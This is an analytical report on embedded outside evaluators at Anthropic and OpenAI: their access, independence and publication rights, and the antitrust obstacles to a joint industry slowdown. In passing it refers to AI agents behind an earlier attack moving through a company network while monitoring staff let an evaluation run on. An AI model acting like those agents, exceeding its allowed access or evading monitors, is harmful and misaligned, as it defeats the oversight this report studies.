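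OpenAI announced four outside assessors on 16 November and said their work would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic had opened its offices to evaluators a month earlier. For the fourth layer, both companies could cite existing committees, OpenAI's SSC and the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board. Meta may have had more to change, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised it in July for giving its board no power over deployment decisions.

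### Why evaluators want to work inside

Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent assessors with employee-level access to check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

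Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its competitors did. Altman replied that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on facts a tester cannot learn from the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking embedded evaluation work, but the events of June and July support the argument.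 The worst mistakes were decisions by OpenAI's staff, which testing a finished model would not have revealed.

Short visits also limit how much evaluators can analyze themselves. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

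### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

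Architecture is the exclusion most likely to affect a safety assessment. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public models, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

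OpenAI's arrangements are shorter and narrower. The published terms allow this comparison:

| Evaluator and host | Length | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Permanent, according to Amodei's plan | Most of what internal risk teams see | Its own findings, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review so far agreed | Material on the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
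| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Evidence on four agreed claims, for selected models and periods | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Its report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

METR will also study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI's fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models as they process information. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

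OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage the sort of person who noticed the agents' behaviour in May and could not get a warning to the right people.

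OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Altman set no date, so OpenAI could still keep the promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the original pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

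### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop a model

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably risk offending a developer. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire declined.

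Access may matter more than money, because the companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce's terms don't specify who can end the pilot early, but OpenAI has little need to dismiss anyone, because the pilot expires after six weeks. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism in the first report. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and can presumably withdraw it the same way.

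None of the evaluators has the power to stop a training run or a release. Amodei has supported giving government that kind of power. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his earlier call for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models.

OpenAI has the closest link between an evaluator and a body that can halt a release, the SSC. Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes to it directly. Six weeks of outside work on alignment tests would help the committee if it later faced a close decision about a model, but won't make up for the committee's lack of staff.

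The size of METR's team is another limit. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks get larger teams with decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also answer to an authority that can give the bank orders, and adding METR staff would not provide one.

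### What the right to publish changes

SecureBio and METR both assess Anthropic, but under different rules that show the difference between reporting to a company and reporting to the public. An evaluator who reports privately can warn the company of a security flaw before attackers learn about it, and managers may speak more openly if they don't expect to read their words in the news. But if managers ignore her, nobody outside the company will know.

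A company that controls publication can also make the evidence look better than it is without changing a word of any report. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, of which 70 are favourable and 30 critical. If the company approves all the favourable ones and a third of the critical ones, the public sees 80 reviews, and the favourable share is:

70 ÷ (70 + 10) = 87.5%, instead of 70%

The approval rule hurts careful companies too, because readers who know about it will discount every favourable review, including the deserved ones. Announcing each review in advance reduces the problem, since people can ask about any that never appear.

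METR's right to publish is strong because it can tell the public when it thinks a redaction is unjustified, without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic and OpenAI had both initially wanted significant control over what reviewers published, according to a Reuters report from days earlier, cited by NDTV.

OpenAI keeps more of that control under its terms. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee had told Apollo that on-call staff saw agents moving through the network on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. If OpenAI refused to confirm the account and the relevant logs fell outside the agreed scope, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. However, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because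 it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Transluce's restriction is more serious because it can study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish the results. If Transluce found a problem in a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, the SSC would learn of it but the public would not.

### Slowing down together

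Evaluators can show whether a company is being careful, but the company still has to compete with others that are less careful. In July, employees of the leading developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first signatories included Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter soon had 1,224 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

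The letter's signatories wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories acknowledged no lab could risk slowing down alone, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Amodei's September essay went further by calling for slower progress now, with common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries.

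American antitrust law makes a private agreement of this kind risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally treat a bare agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A pact not to train or release stronger models could look very much like such an agreement. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

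A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, and a group of competitors could not overrule that choice by arguing that competition was harmful. AI developers would have to show that their agreement was not a decision to compete less.

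Several kinds of cooperation are safer:

- **Joint safety standards.** Courts usually weigh the benefits of a standard against its harm to competition, especially if each company still decides its own pace. The accord's promise to meet and develop standards fits here, provided the companies don't also discuss release dates.
- **Separate decisions.** A company can slow down by itself, even if it hopes that others will follow.
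- **Joint lobbying.** Competitors may generally ask the government together for a law that restricts them all.
- **An agreement under government supervision.** Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. Congress could also pass a specific exemption.

Trump's signature on the accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that tacit approval from federal officials would not have protected oil companies that fixed prices. The letter's appeal to Washington therefore makes legal sense, because the government can authorise a slowdown that the companies could not arrange themselves without legal risk.

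The president has shown little interest in authorising one. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Such delays show that a company can act alone when one product has a problem, but not that it could fall behind for a year and remain at the frontier.

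As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it would lose to its rivals without AI-accelerated research, which supports the second half of that argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. The two positions are consistent if the limits bind everyone, but they give little reason to expect Anthropic to accept a limit that puts it at a disadvantage before its rivals do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence.

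### Which weaknesses remain

The accord and the evaluators answer some of the weaknesses of earlier pledges much better than others:

| Weakness of earlier pledges | What the accord changes | What embedded evaluators change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside checked compliance | It calls for an outside auditor, whom the company chooses | METR can check most of Anthropic's practices; OpenAI's assessors check agreed topics |
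| Companies controlled the evidence about themselves | Very little, since auditors report to the board | METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without consent |
| Internal models often escaped the rules | It covers models in training | They can study these models, though Transluce cannot publish the results |
| Vague wording let companies judge themselves | Very little | They can publicly dispute a generous interpretation |
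| Nobody outside could order a remedy | It leaves remedies to the company's own directors | Nothing |
| The company could withdraw alone | Nothing | Nothing, though sending evaluators home would attract attention |
| Competitors might carry on | Six companies make the same promises, with no limit on pace | They could verify that each company was keeping a joint agreement |

The last entry could become the most valuable. If a company promises to pause only while its rivals do, it needs to know whether they have paused, and the companies are unlikely to open their training systems to one another. An evaluator with access to several companies could confirm, without sharing their secrets, that each had paused. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its current access at OpenAI is too narrow to confirm a pause.

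Anthropic could fix the withdrawal problem without waiting for Congress by writing METR's access and publication rights into the framework it maintains under SB 53. Violating those rights could then expose Anthropic to state penalties, and it could not remove them quietly.
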